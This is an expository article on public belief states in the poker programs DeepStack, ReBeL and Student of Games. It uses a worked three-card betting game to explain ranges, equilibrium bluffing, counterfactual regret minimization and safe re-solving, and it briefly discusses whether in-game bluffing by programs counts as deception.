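# Public belief states in DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games, and whether they represent opponents' beliefs

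## Ranges, bluffing and equilibrium in games with hidden cards

DeepStack (2017), ReBeL (2020) and Student of Games (2021, with a journal version in 2023) are computer programs that play games with hidden information, mainly poker. A chess program can see the whole board and search ahead from it. A poker program cannot search in the same way, because the value of a bet depends on cards the program cannot see and on how the opponent interprets the bet. All three programs therefore compute with probability distributions over the hands each player might hold. Later papers call a set of these distributions, together with everything all the players can see, a public belief state.

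The word "belief" suggests that such a program represents what its opponent believes, and perhaps that it bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. Checking whether this is right requires a little game theory, most of which can be explained with a three-card game.

### Private and public information

In poker, each player's hidden cards are private information, while the bets and face-up cards are public information. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) divides the state of a poker game in this way. A player's *information state* is everything that player has observed and done so far, including their private cards. The *public state* is everything that all players have observed so far. One public state is compatible with many information states, one for each hand a player could be holding.

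A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each information state. It covers the hands a player might have held as well as the one the player actually has. This matters in poker because what a bet reveals about a hand depends on what the same player would have done with other hands.

A player's *range* is a probability distribution over the private hands they may hold, given the public state and their strategy. It cannot be worked out from the bets alone, because it depends on the strategy.

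### A betting game with three cards

There are 2 chips in the pot. Player A holds an ace or a queen, with probability 1/2 each, and player B holds a king. Both players know all of this, but only A knows which card A has. A may check or bet 2 chips. If A checks, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If A bets, B may fold, which gives A the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips, and then the player with the higher card wins the whole pot.

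The table counts chips from the moment before A acts. The 2 chips already in the pot belong to neither player, and any new bet is subtracted from the total of the player who makes it.

| Course of play | A holds the ace | A holds the queen |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A +2, B 0 | A 0, B +2 |
| A bets, B folds | A +2, B 0 | A +2, B 0 |
| A bets, B calls | A +4, B −2 | A −2, B +4 |

Each pair of numbers adds up to 2. If each player put one chip into the pot earlier and we subtract it, each pair adds up to zero. This makes it a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Subtracting a constant doesn't change either player's best decision, so from here on we measure outcomes by A's share of the pot.

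The game is a small case of Basic Endgame, Ferguson and Ferguson's model of the last betting round in a real hand, from *The Endgame in Poker*. The model simplifies by assuming that both players agree on the probability that A has the winning card. Ferguson and Ferguson acknowledge that such agreement would be remarkable in a real game after several rounds of betting.

Suppose now that A always bets the ace and bets the queen with probability q. Over many deals A bets an ace in 1/2 of them and a queen in q/2 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a bet comes from the ace:

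P(ace, given a bet) = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + q)

If A never bluffs, q is 0 and a bet means A has the ace. If A always bluffs, q is 1 and B learns nothing from a bet, so A's range stays at 1/2 ace and 1/2 queen. If q is 1/2, A's range after a bet is 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen. B sees the same 2 chips go into the pot in all three cases, and the range differs only because A's strategy does. A check always means a queen, because A never checks the ace. B's range is the king with probability 1 throughout, because B's card is known from the start.

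### Solving the game

A *Nash equilibrium*, or simply equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least a certain amount, called the value of the game to that player, whatever the opponent does.

When A holds the ace, checking wins 2 chips, while betting wins 2 if B folds and 4 if B calls, so A loses nothing by betting and may gain. The remaining decisions are whether A bets with the queen and whether B calls a bet.

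No pair of fixed plans is stable. If A never bluffs, B should fold to every bet, and A averages 1 chip. But if B always folds, A should bluff with every queen, which raises A's average to 2. B should then call every time, which brings A back down to 1. If B always calls, A should stop bluffing, which raises the average to 2 again, and B then goes back to folding. So in equilibrium both players have to mix their actions at random, and a player will mix two actions only if neither is better than the other. Each player therefore chooses probabilities that give the opponent nothing to gain by preferring one action over the other, which Ferguson and Ferguson call the Indifference Principle.

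Take B first. Folding is worth 0. Calling loses 2 against the ace and wins 4 against the queen, and B faces them with the probabilities from Bayes' rule. B is indifferent when

−2 × 1/(1 + q) + 4 × q/(1 + q) = 0

which gives 4q = 2, so q = 1/2. A bets the queen half the time.

Now let c be the probability that B calls. Checking the queen is worth 0 to A. Betting it wins 2 when B folds and loses 2 when B calls, so A is indifferent when

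2 × (1 − c) − 2 × c = 0

and c = 1/2. B calls half the time. Note the crossover here: B's payoffs fix how often A bluffs, and A's payoffs fix how often B calls.

With these strategies, A wins 2 chips half the time and 4 chips the other half when holding the ace, or 3 on average. With the queen, A wins 0 on average, whether or not A bets. A holds each card half the time, so A's expected share of the pot is 1.5 chips and B's is 0.5. Ferguson and Ferguson's general formulas give the same result for an ante of 1, a bet of 2 and a winning probability of 1/2, expressed as a net gain of 0.5 after subtracting A's ante.

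Betting the queen earns A no more on average than checking it. The profit from bluffing comes when A holds the ace, because B has to call some of the time and A wins more with the ace when B calls. Without bluffs, B would have no reason to call. If B knows A's bluffing rate, q, and responds as well as possible, B folds every time when q is below 1/2, and A averages 1 + q. When q is above 1/2, B calls every time and A averages 2 − q. A does best at q = 1/2, averaging 1.5, and any other rate falls short of that by the distance between q and 1/2. This shortfall is the strategy's *exploitability*, the amount it loses, relative to equilibrium, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Never bluffing and always bluffing each have an exploitability of half a chip.

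That result depends on B adjusting. Against an opponent who calls exactly half the time no matter what, A gets 1.5 at any bluffing rate, including zero. Bluffing at the equilibrium rate protects A from an opponent who would learn, or already knew, that A never bluffed.

The right amount of bluffing also depends on how likely the bettor is to hold the better hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same rule in its own notation and works out a case in which the potential bluffer, A, has only a 1/4 chance of the better hand. With a bet the size of the pot, A should bluff with 1/6 of the losing hands. B still calls half the time. A's betting range still contains two winning hands for every bluff, because B is still risking 2 chips to gain 4. If A's chance of holding the ace rises to 2/3 or more, A bets every hand and B always folds.

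Mathematicians noticed early that bluffing emerged from their calculations without being assumed. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn remarked that poker players generally regarded bluffing as a matter of psychology and so beyond the reach of mathematics. He then solved a two-player game with a three-card deck, assuming nothing about the players' psychology. In his solution, when the first player passes and the second holds the lowest card, the second player bluffs exactly one third of the time by betting.

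### How programs find an equilibrium

Solving indifference equations by hand is impractical in a full-sized game, so the usual method is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a self-play algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays both sides over many rounds. For every action in each information state, it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. In the next round it picks actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets, or evenly if there are none. It calculates regrets from *counterfactual values*, which are the expected values to a player of reaching a public state with a particular hand, supposing the player had tried to reach it. If B calls half the time, the counterfactual values for A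 after a bet are 3 with the ace and 0 with the queen. The program calculates the queen's value even in rounds where A's current strategy never bets it, so it can detect that it has been bluffing too little.

One can follow the first few rounds of the three-card game on paper. Every probability starts at one half, and both players update after each round. At first A bets only half the aces, so calling looks good to B, who calls every time in rounds two and three. Bluffing then loses money, and A stops doing it in round three. By round five B folds every time, and in round seven A is bluffing again, with two thirds of the queens. The current strategies keep swinging like this, but their average over all rounds approaches equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games the average gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion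 to one over the square root of the number of rounds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows something similar in rock-paper-scissors. When two players use the same regret rule, their current strategies keep cycling, but after 20,000 rounds their average strategy is within a percentage point of one third for each action.

By 2015, researchers using a faster variant of the algorithm had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the size of that game as about 3 × 10^17 states. The no-limit version, in which players choose their bet sizes, has more than 10^160 decision points by Moravčík and colleagues' count, too many for any program to store a strategy for all of them. DeepStack and its successors instead work out a strategy for the current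 part of the game, and they need ranges as a starting point.

### Why a bluffing program raises the question of deception

When A bets the queen and B folds the king, B gives up the better hand because A's bet looked like a bet on a stronger one. Between two people, most of us would call that deception, though of a harmless and agreed-upon kind. John von Neumann, who founded modern game theory, made the same connection in a remark that Moravčík and colleagues quote, describing real life as full of bluffing, small deceptions and "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

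Researchers disagree about whether a machine's bluffs count as deception. Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023) includes the bluffs of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, among its examples of AI deception. Their definition is based on behaviour and, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. By contrast, *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats random mixing of the kind A uses as mere unpredictability. In its model, a player who follows a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy is not deceiving anyone.

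Bluffing alone is weak evidence that a program represents beliefs about its opponent. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained a CFR program against a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from experience how much each action tends to win, in a simplified form of poker. Both programs bluffed. The CFR program bluffed more often, but the opponent folded to roughly the same share of each program's bluffs. The training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the deep Q-network learned to bluff without being given a range to compute with.

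DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games compute with ranges, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that they represent opponents' beliefs. In the three-card game, a program playing A can work out that after its bet the range is 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen. B should assign these probabilities if B knows A's strategy and applies Bayes' rule. The program knows which card it has, so the range can hardly describe its own uncertainty. The range may also differ from B's actual beliefs, even though it is natural to read it as a description of them. B may be a person who has never heard of Bayes' rule and is quite sure that A has the ace.

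## What a public belief state is

When A bets in the three-card game, anyone who knows A's strategy can work out that A's range is 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen. B's range is the king with probability 1. These two ranges, together with the public facts that the pot held 2 chips and A has bet 2 more, make up a *public belief state* (PBS).

Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, write a PBS as β = (s_pub, r). The first part, s_pub, is the public state. The second, r, is a pair of probability distributions, one over the information states player 1 could be in and one over those player 2 could be in. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, the paper that introduced ReBeL, give a version for any number of players:

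β = (ΔS₁(s_pub), …, ΔS_N(s_pub))

Here Sᵢ(s_pub) is the set of information states player i could be in, given the public state, and Δ stands for a probability distribution over that set. Neither definition includes the players' actual cards.

Brown and colleagues use a dice game to show how private and public information differ. Two players roll two dice each, leaving one in view and hiding the other. Player 1 has a hidden 3 and a visible 4, and player 2 has a hidden 5 and a visible 6. Player 2 knows every die except player 1's hidden one, so six *histories* (full courses of the game, including the hidden parts) are consistent with player 2's information state. The public information is consistent with 6 × 6 = 36 histories, because each hidden die could show any face. A PBS describes the situation with twelve probabilities, six for each hidden die, all 1/6 at the start.

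Now suppose the players bet, and player 1's strategy is to raise with a hidden 3 or higher and never with less. After a raise, player 1's range is 1/4 on each face from 3 to 6 and zero on 1 and 2. As with A's bets, a different strategy would give a different range, and so a different PBS, in the same public state.

For the three-card game, with A bluffing at the equilibrium rate of one half, there are three PBSs to consider:

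| Public state | How often it occurs | A's range | B's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has not acted yet | always | ace 1/2, queen 1/2 | king 1 |
| A has bet | 3/4 of deals | ace 2/3, queen 1/3 | king 1 |
| A has checked | 1/4 of deals | queen 1 | king 1 |

A range depends only on public information and strategies, so it can differ from what a player would conclude after looking at their own cards. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Kuhn poker, in which two players are each dealt one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Suppose the first player always checks the jack and the queen, and checks the king two thirds of the time. After a check, the first player's range is 0.375 jack, 0.375 queen and 0.25 king. This is what an onlooker who had seen neither card would conclude. A second player who holds the queen knows that the first player doesn't have it, and should assign 0.6 to the jack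 and 0.4 to the king, so Garrido-Merchán isn't quite right to call the range the second player's belief. In the game between A and B, the range for A's card does match B's belief, because everyone already knows B's card.

### The referee game

Brown and colleagues explain the purpose of a PBS by comparing two games. In the first, each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the second, only a referee can see the players' cards. On their turn, players announce the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards. The referee then acts for the player, choosing an action at random using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card.

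In the three-card game, A might announce that the referee should always bet with the ace and bet half the time with the queen. The referee looks at the card and bets. A and B both know the announced strategy and have seen the bet, but neither has seen the card, so both assign probability 2/3 to the ace.

Because the players in the referee game always have the same information, it is a game of *perfect information*, like chess, with a PBS in place of a board position. In the 52-card game, a PBS consists of the public observations and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of the 52 cards.

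The referee doesn't change the game, because a strategy in ordinary poker already gives a probability for every action with every hand. A player who announces these probabilities and lets the referee act on them takes each action as often as a player who looks at the card and follows the strategy in person. Players can also carry out at an ordinary table any strategy they could announce to a referee. Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected winnings in both games, which Brown and colleagues call "strategically identical".

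The lists are much longer in real poker. A Texas hold'em player has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands. ReBeL's neural network takes a probability for each possible hand of each of the two players, or 2,652 probabilities in total. Its input also includes eight numbers that describe the face-up cards, the size of the pot relative to the players' chips, whose turn it is and which player's values the network should calculate. The network doesn't need the whole betting history, because much of it no longer matters once the ranges are known.

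### The assumption that everyone knows the strategies

Players in the referee game hear each other's announcements, while poker players don't reveal their strategies. Brown and colleagues remove this difference by assuming that the rules and all the players' strategies are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The assumption also covers the search algorithm a program uses to work out its strategy, but not the results of its random choices. For example, B knows that A bets half the time with a queen, but not whether A would bet with a queen on this deal.

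The assumption is common in game theory. One argument for it, which Brown and colleagues mention, is that an opponent who played repeatedly would eventually work out a player's strategy. That is a good reason to prepare a program for opponents who know its strategy, but a weaker reason for treating the strategy of a person it has just met as known. In a real match, ReBeL has to assume a strategy for that person in order to compute a PBS.

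Even if we accept the assumption, "strategically identical" needs a qualification, because an equilibrium of the game with announcements may not be an equilibrium of the original game (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2023, *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*).

The three-card game illustrates the problem. In the referee version, B hears A's bluffing rate before responding. Suppose B folds if the rate is one half or less and calls if it is higher. A then does best by announcing one half. B folds, and A earns 1.5 chips on average. Calling at that rate is worth exactly as much to B as folding, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, and this is an equilibrium. But at an ordinary table, where B doesn't hear the rate, B's equilibrium strategy amounts to folding to every bet. A can then bet every queen and average 2 chips.

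Sokota and colleagues prove that strategies derived from an equilibrium of the announcement game can be maximally exploitable, so Garrido-Merchán's claim that the equilibria carry over is too strong. The game's value and the first player's opening strategy do carry over. Players who act later cause the problem, because they can respond carelessly once the earlier player has committed to a strategy.

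Sokota and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for randomness to the payoffs, which leaves only one equilibrium. They prove that this equilibrium carries over to the original game, and that making the bonus small enough brings it as close as desired to an ordinary equilibrium. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games use other safeguards.

### Why a position has no value without the ranges

A chess program can look one move ahead and score each move by the value of the position it leads to. Brown and colleagues use a modified game of Rock-Paper-Scissors to show why this method fails when information is hidden. The winner gets one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2.

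Against an opponent who plays this way, rock loses 1 point 40% of the time and wins 2 points 20% of the time, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero. A program that looks one move ahead using these equilibrium values therefore has no basis for playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. By those values, choosing rock every time is just as good, although player 2 could beat it every time with paper.

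The calculation works if we give a value to player 1's whole distribution of choices. The table shows player 1's average payoff against each of player 2's three replies. The distribution's value is the lowest of these payoffs, since player 2 will pick the reply that is worst for player 1.

| Player 1's probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) | Player 2 plays rock | Player 2 plays paper | Player 2 plays scissors | Value to player 1 |
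|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, player 1 has chosen and player 2 hasn't, so the public state is the same. But its value ranges from −1 to 0 depending on player 1's distribution. The equilibrium distribution has a higher value than any other, so a search that uses these values can find it.

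This also happens between partners. Sokota and colleagues give an example in which two players win if they choose the same side of a coin, but the second can't see what the first chose. If the first chooses heads with probability p, the second can match it with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. So we can't tell how good the second player's position is without knowing p.

### One value for each public belief state

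In a two-player zero-sum game, every PBS has a single value for each player, which is what the player can expect to win if the referee draws hands from the two ranges and both players then follow an equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, but they all give the same expected winnings. ReBeL's theoretical guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games.

In the three-card game, let x be the probability that A has the ace after a bet. If B folds, A gets 2 chips. If B calls, A gets 4 with the ace and −2 with the queen, for an average of 4x − 2(1 − x) = 6x − 2. B chooses whichever leaves A with less, so the value to A is

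V(x) = min(2, 6x − 2)

In equilibrium x is 2/3 and the value after a bet is 2. Checking reveals the queen and is worth 0. A bets on 3/4 of deals, so the value of the whole game is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 = 1.5 chips.

V(x) rises in a straight line from −2 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2/3, then stays flat. For any fixed reply by B, A's average winnings plotted against x form a straight line. B picks the reply with the lowest line at each x, so V(x) is *concave*, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Brown and colleagues show that the value of a PBS always has this shape as a player's own range varies.

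They also prove a theorem that connects the value of a PBS to the values of individual hands. A hand's value equals the value of the PBS plus the slope of the value in the direction of that hand. In symbols,

v(s | β) = V(β) + g · ŝ

where s is the hand, ŝ is the direction in which its probability increases, and g is the slope. With only two hands, we can read the result off the graph. Draw a straight line that touches the curve at the current value of x without passing below the curve anywhere. The height of this line at x = 1 is the value of the ace, and its height at x = 0 is the value of the queen.

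At x = 1/2, B's best reply is to call. The line there is 6x − 2, so the ace is worth 4 to A and the queen −2. At x = 0.9, B's best reply is to fold, so the line is flat and both hands are worth 2.

At x = 2/3 the curve has a corner, and many lines touch it there, one for each rate at which B might call. If B calls half the time, the line is 3x, so the ace is worth 3 and the queen is worth 0, as in the original solution. If B always folds, both hands are worth 2. So the value of the PBS is unique, but the values of individual hands may depend on which equilibrium the players follow from that point. Brown and colleagues also note this.

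According to the theorem, a program could in principle store one number for each PBS and recover the hand values from the slopes. ReBeL instead learns the hand values directly, because its search algorithm needs them.

### Origins in cooperative problems

The idea comes from decentralized control, where there is no opponent. The field studies systems such as sensor networks and power grids, in which several controllers pursue a common goal with different information. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis solved a broad class of these problems by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share. Because the right action may depend on something only one controller knows, the coordinator gives each controller a *prescription* rather than a specific action. A prescription is a rule that specifies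 an action for each piece of private information the controller might have. The announcement in the referee game is a prescription that includes probabilities.

In their simplest example, two controllers see the same shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. Each controller can see four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the shared bit chooses a prescription for each controller, which is a rule for turning the private bit into an action. There are four possible prescriptions per controller, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total instead of 256.

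Nayyar and colleagues then prove that the controllers can achieve the same results with or without the coordinator. This turns the problem into one with a single decision-maker who can't see everything, for which standard methods already existed. Such a decision-maker can base every choice on a probability distribution over what it can't see, which here is the state of the system and all the controllers' private information, given what they share. Nayyar and colleagues call this distribution the *common information state*, and it is the forerunner of the PBS. The controllers don't need a real coordinator, because if they agree on a plan in advance, each can work out the prescriptions from the shared information.

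Earlier versions existed for more specialized problems. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several, including one for controllers who learn the system's state after a delay. Sokota and colleagues also credit Oliehoek, and Dibangoye and colleagues, with independently discovering similar methods in 2013.

Garrido-Merchán describes a later version, published by Dibangoye and colleagues in 2016, for partners who may share no observations. It uses a probability distribution over combinations of the state of the world and everything each partner has seen and done. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each receive a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The distribution has eight entries, one for each combination of the victim's location and the two signals. The probability that the victim is on the left and both signals are correct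 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability that the victim is on the left and both signals are wrong is 0.02.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) applied the idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A hint conveys more than its literal content, because a partner can infer something from the player's choice of that hint over others. Each player could model this by representing what the others believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on, but this quickly becomes too much to compute. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) replaces these layers with a single *public belief*, a distribution over all the hidden cards given only what everyone can see. Each player computes it separately with the same algorithm and gets the same answer.

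In BAD, an imaginary third party who sees only public information chooses a rule that assigns one action to each set of cards the acting player might see. The acting player takes the action assigned to the cards they actually see, and the other players rule out every set of cards for which the rule would have produced a different action. Calculating the beliefs exactly would take too long in Hanabi, so BAD approximates them by treating the hidden cards as independent of one another. Its beliefs still had 40% less uncertainty about the cards than beliefs based only on the literal content of the hints. In the two-player game, BAD averaged 24.174 points, compared with 24.9 for the best known play by partners who cheat by looking at their own cards.

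In BAD, the players' strategies are common knowledge because of how the system works. Foerster and colleagues train the players together, and the players share a random number seed before the game, so they all select the same rule at every turn. Sharing a seed would hurt a player who bluffs. If A and B shared one, B would know on each deal whether A's rule was to bet a queen or check it. B would call A's bets in the first case and fold to them in the second, and A would average 1 chip instead of 1.5.

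## DeepStack keeps its own range and bounds on the opponent's values

Partners in Hanabi can agree on a strategy before they play, but a poker program doesn't know its opponent's strategy. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the program guesses the strategy, works out the opponent's range from the guess and looks for the best reply, the opponent can adapt to whatever the program assumes. In the three-card game, if B assumed that A bluffed at the equilibrium rate, B might fold every time, and A could then bluff with every queen.

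Between decisions, DeepStack stores two lists. One is its own range, even though it can see its own hand. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much that hand should be worth to the opponent. Moravčík and colleagues write that their method "never keeps track of the opponent's range".

### Continual re-solving

A program that has followed a good strategy up to some point in a game can delete that strategy and compute an equally safe one for the rest of the game, if it has kept its own range and the opponent's counterfactual values under the old strategy. This is called *re-solving*. DeepStack re-solves whenever it has to act and deletes the result after a single action, so it never needs a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues call this *continual re-solving*.

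At the start of a game, DeepStack gives every hand in its own range the same probability. For each hand the opponent could hold, it sets the limit to the value of being dealt that hand, which it estimates by solving a simplified game from the first move. After that, it follows three rules for updating its range and the limits.

| Event | DeepStack's own range | Limits on the opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
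| DeepStack acts | Update by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities just computed for every hand | Replace with the values computed for the chosen action |
| A card is turned face up | Set hands containing that card to zero | Replace with the values the last re-solve gave for that card |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

The first rule applies, for example, when DeepStack plays as A. It computes that it should always bet with an ace and bet half the time with a queen, and then it bets. It updates its own range from 1/2 ace and 1/2 queen to 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen. It also records 0 as the value of B's king, because calling and folding now both earn B 0 on average.

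Under the third rule, DeepStack updates the pot size after the opponent bets but changes neither list, even though a bet is the best evidence it gets about the opponent's cards. The lists can stay the same because the limits already allow for the opponent's best action with each hand. With the ace, A can get 3 chips by betting and 2 by checking, so the limit for the ace is 3. With the queen, A gets 0 either way, so the limit is 0. Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability doesn't increase, whichever action the opponent took, if its strategy for the rest of the game limits every hand to the value of that hand's best action.

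### Finding the calling rate without A's range

Now suppose DeepStack plays B and A has just bet. DeepStack has stored its own range, which is the king with probability 1, and bounds on A's values of 3 for the ace and 0 for the queen. It has to compute a calling rate, c.

Against that rate, betting earns A an average of 2 + 2c chips with the ace and 2 − 4c with the queen. Keeping both hands within their limits requires

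2 + 2c ≤ 3, so c ≤ 1/2

2 − 4c ≤ 0, so c ≥ 1/2

Only c = 1/2 satisfies both, so B calls half the time. If B called less often, A would profit from bluffing with the queen, and if B called more often, A would earn too much with the ace. The calculation doesn't use the probability that A has the ace.

Full-sized poker has too many hands and future bets to solve such inequalities one by one. DeepStack instead solves a *gadget game*, a modified version of the rest of the game. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced this technique. The gadget game deals the opponent a hand, then lets them either stop and collect the limit for that hand or play on against DeepStack's new strategy. The probabilities of the deal depend on the deck and on DeepStack's own play, but not on how the opponent has played.

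In the three-card game, A receives the ace or the queen with probability 1/2 each. The table shows A's best choices against different calling rates.

| How often B calls | Ace, if A plays on | Queen, if A plays on | A's best choices | A's average in the gadget game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | Stop with the ace, play on with the queen | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | 1 | Stop with the ace, play on with the queen | 2 |
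| 1/2 | 3 | 0 | Either choice, with both hands | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 3.5 | −1 | Play on with the ace, stop with the queen | 1.75 |
| Always | 4 | −2 | Play on with the ace, stop with the queen | 2 |

B calls half the time to keep A's average as low as possible. If B called at any other rate, one of A's hands would earn more than its limit, and A would play on with that hand.

Burch and colleagues prove that a new strategy for the rest of the game is at least as safe as the old one if no opposing hand can earn more against it than before. They illustrate this with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which player 1 secretly chooses first. In equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0 to player 1. If player 2 re-solves carelessly and always plays rock, their values become 0, 1 and −1. Paper is now worth more than its limit of 0, so player 1 would gain by switching to it.

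The protection applies only to the opponent's values. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) notes that a solution of the gadget game needn't preserve the counterfactual values of the player who is re-solving. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) still uses the construction to protect a strategy that a program revises during play. ReBeL has a different safeguard, while Student of Games keeps a form of safe re-solving.

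### Bets outside the plan

Earlier programs worked out a strategy in advance for a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet a different amount, they rounded it to the nearest planned size, and opponents could exploit this rounding. DeepStack doesn't need to round, because it re-solves from the actual pot and its bounds on the opponent's values don't depend on which bet the opponent chose.

Suppose A bets 1 chip, although DeepStack planned only for a bet of 2. If B calls at rate c, the ace is worth 2 + c to A and the queen 2 − 3c. The limits are still 3 and 0, so B can keep A within them by calling at any rate from 2/3 upwards. A then gains nothing by betting 1 chip rather than making a bet DeepStack had considered.

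If A bets 4 chips, no calling rate keeps both hands within their limits. The ace is worth 2 + 4c, which stays within its limit only if c is at most 1/4, while the queen is worth 2 − 6c, which requires c to be at least 1/3. The gadget game's solution is for B to call 1/3 of the time, which holds the queen to 0 and gives the ace 1/3 of a chip more than its limit. This is also B's equilibrium reply to a bet of that size. But because A has the ace half the time, A now averages 1/6 of a chip more than DeepStack estimated when it set the limits.

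DeepStack can generally respond sensibly to a bet that its search left out, but it may have underestimated the opponent's options. Zarick and colleagues argue that using a few well-chosen bet sizes makes this a minor problem in practice.

### Probabilities for hands DeepStack doesn't hold

Every re-solve produces action probabilities for all the hands DeepStack could have in the current public state. When it plays A, the result is a small table:

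| Hand | Check | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0 | 1 |
| Queen | 1/2 | 1/2 |

DeepStack's real card determines which row it uses. If it holds the queen, it bets or checks with equal probability. After it bets, it updates its range by applying Bayes' rule to the whole "Bet" column, so the result is the same whichever card it holds.

In Texas hold'em, DeepStack's range can include as many as 1,326 possible hands, but DeepStack holds only one of them. The others still matter, because a bluff works only if DeepStack would have made the same bet with strong hands.

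### Where the opponent's range reappears

DeepStack does compute a range for its opponent when it solves the gadget game, because its solver, CFR, requires one in every iteration. CFR starts with an arbitrary opponent range and keeps regrets for stopping and playing on with each hand. The probability of playing on with each hand gives the opponent's range for the next iteration. If B currently folds too often, for example, playing on with the queen earns A more than stopping, so A plays on with the queen more often in later iterations. Calling then becomes more attractive to B.

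In the three-card game, B will mix calling and folding only if A plays on with a range of 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen, which is the equilibrium range. The solver recovers this range from the limits and the payoffs, without being given how often A bluffs.

The reconstructed range doesn't depend on how the actual opponent plays. If A bets every queen, A's true range after a bet is 1/2 ace and 1/2 queen. DeepStack still reconstructs 2/3 and 1/3 and calls half the time, leaving A with an average of 1.5 chips. Calling every time would cut that to 1, but DeepStack doesn't try to detect that A bluffs too much.

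At the end of a re-solve, the main algorithm passes on only DeepStack's own range and the opponent's values. To save time, the program that played professionals also used an estimate of the opponent's range on its first action in a betting round, when the calculation is largest. This estimate came from DeepStack's own solution in its last re-solve of the previous round, not from any record of how that opponent tended to play. The claim that DeepStack never keeps track of the opponent's range is therefore true of continual re-solving as a method, but not quite true of this program.

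DeepStack used the estimate in two ways, both with a weight of 0.9.

When the opponent had already acted in the round, DeepStack used a conservative form of the gadget game, which deals the opponent's hand from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% uniform range. The opponent can still stop with any hand. If the estimate for A is 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen, the mixture is 0.65 ace and 0.35 queen. B's best calling rate is still 1/2, as it would be for any mixture that included both cards. A bad estimate may slow the calculation, but it doesn't remove the theoretical guarantee.

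When DeepStack was first to act in the round, it used an *aggressive* form. With probability 0.9, the opponent gets a hand drawn from the estimated range and has to play on. Otherwise, the opponent gets a random hand and can stop. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this form loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

DeepStack wouldn't use the aggressive form against A's bet, because A has already acted, but applying it there shows the risk. If the estimated probability of the ace is 2/3, B calls half the time, as before. If the estimate is 0.8, B does best in the modified gadget game by always folding, which A could exploit by betting every queen. B calls at the right rate only when the estimate is between about 0.65 and 0.70. DeepStack gains speed but becomes open to the problem the gadget game was designed to prevent.

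### A value network trained on random ranges

DeepStack also needs both players' ranges when it stops looking ahead. Early in a game it can't calculate to the end, so it looks as far as the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what happens afterwards. The network takes the pot size, the face-up cards and a range for each player, and returns a counterfactual value for each hand either player could hold. Since the ranges change in every iteration of CFR, the solver has to run the network again each time.

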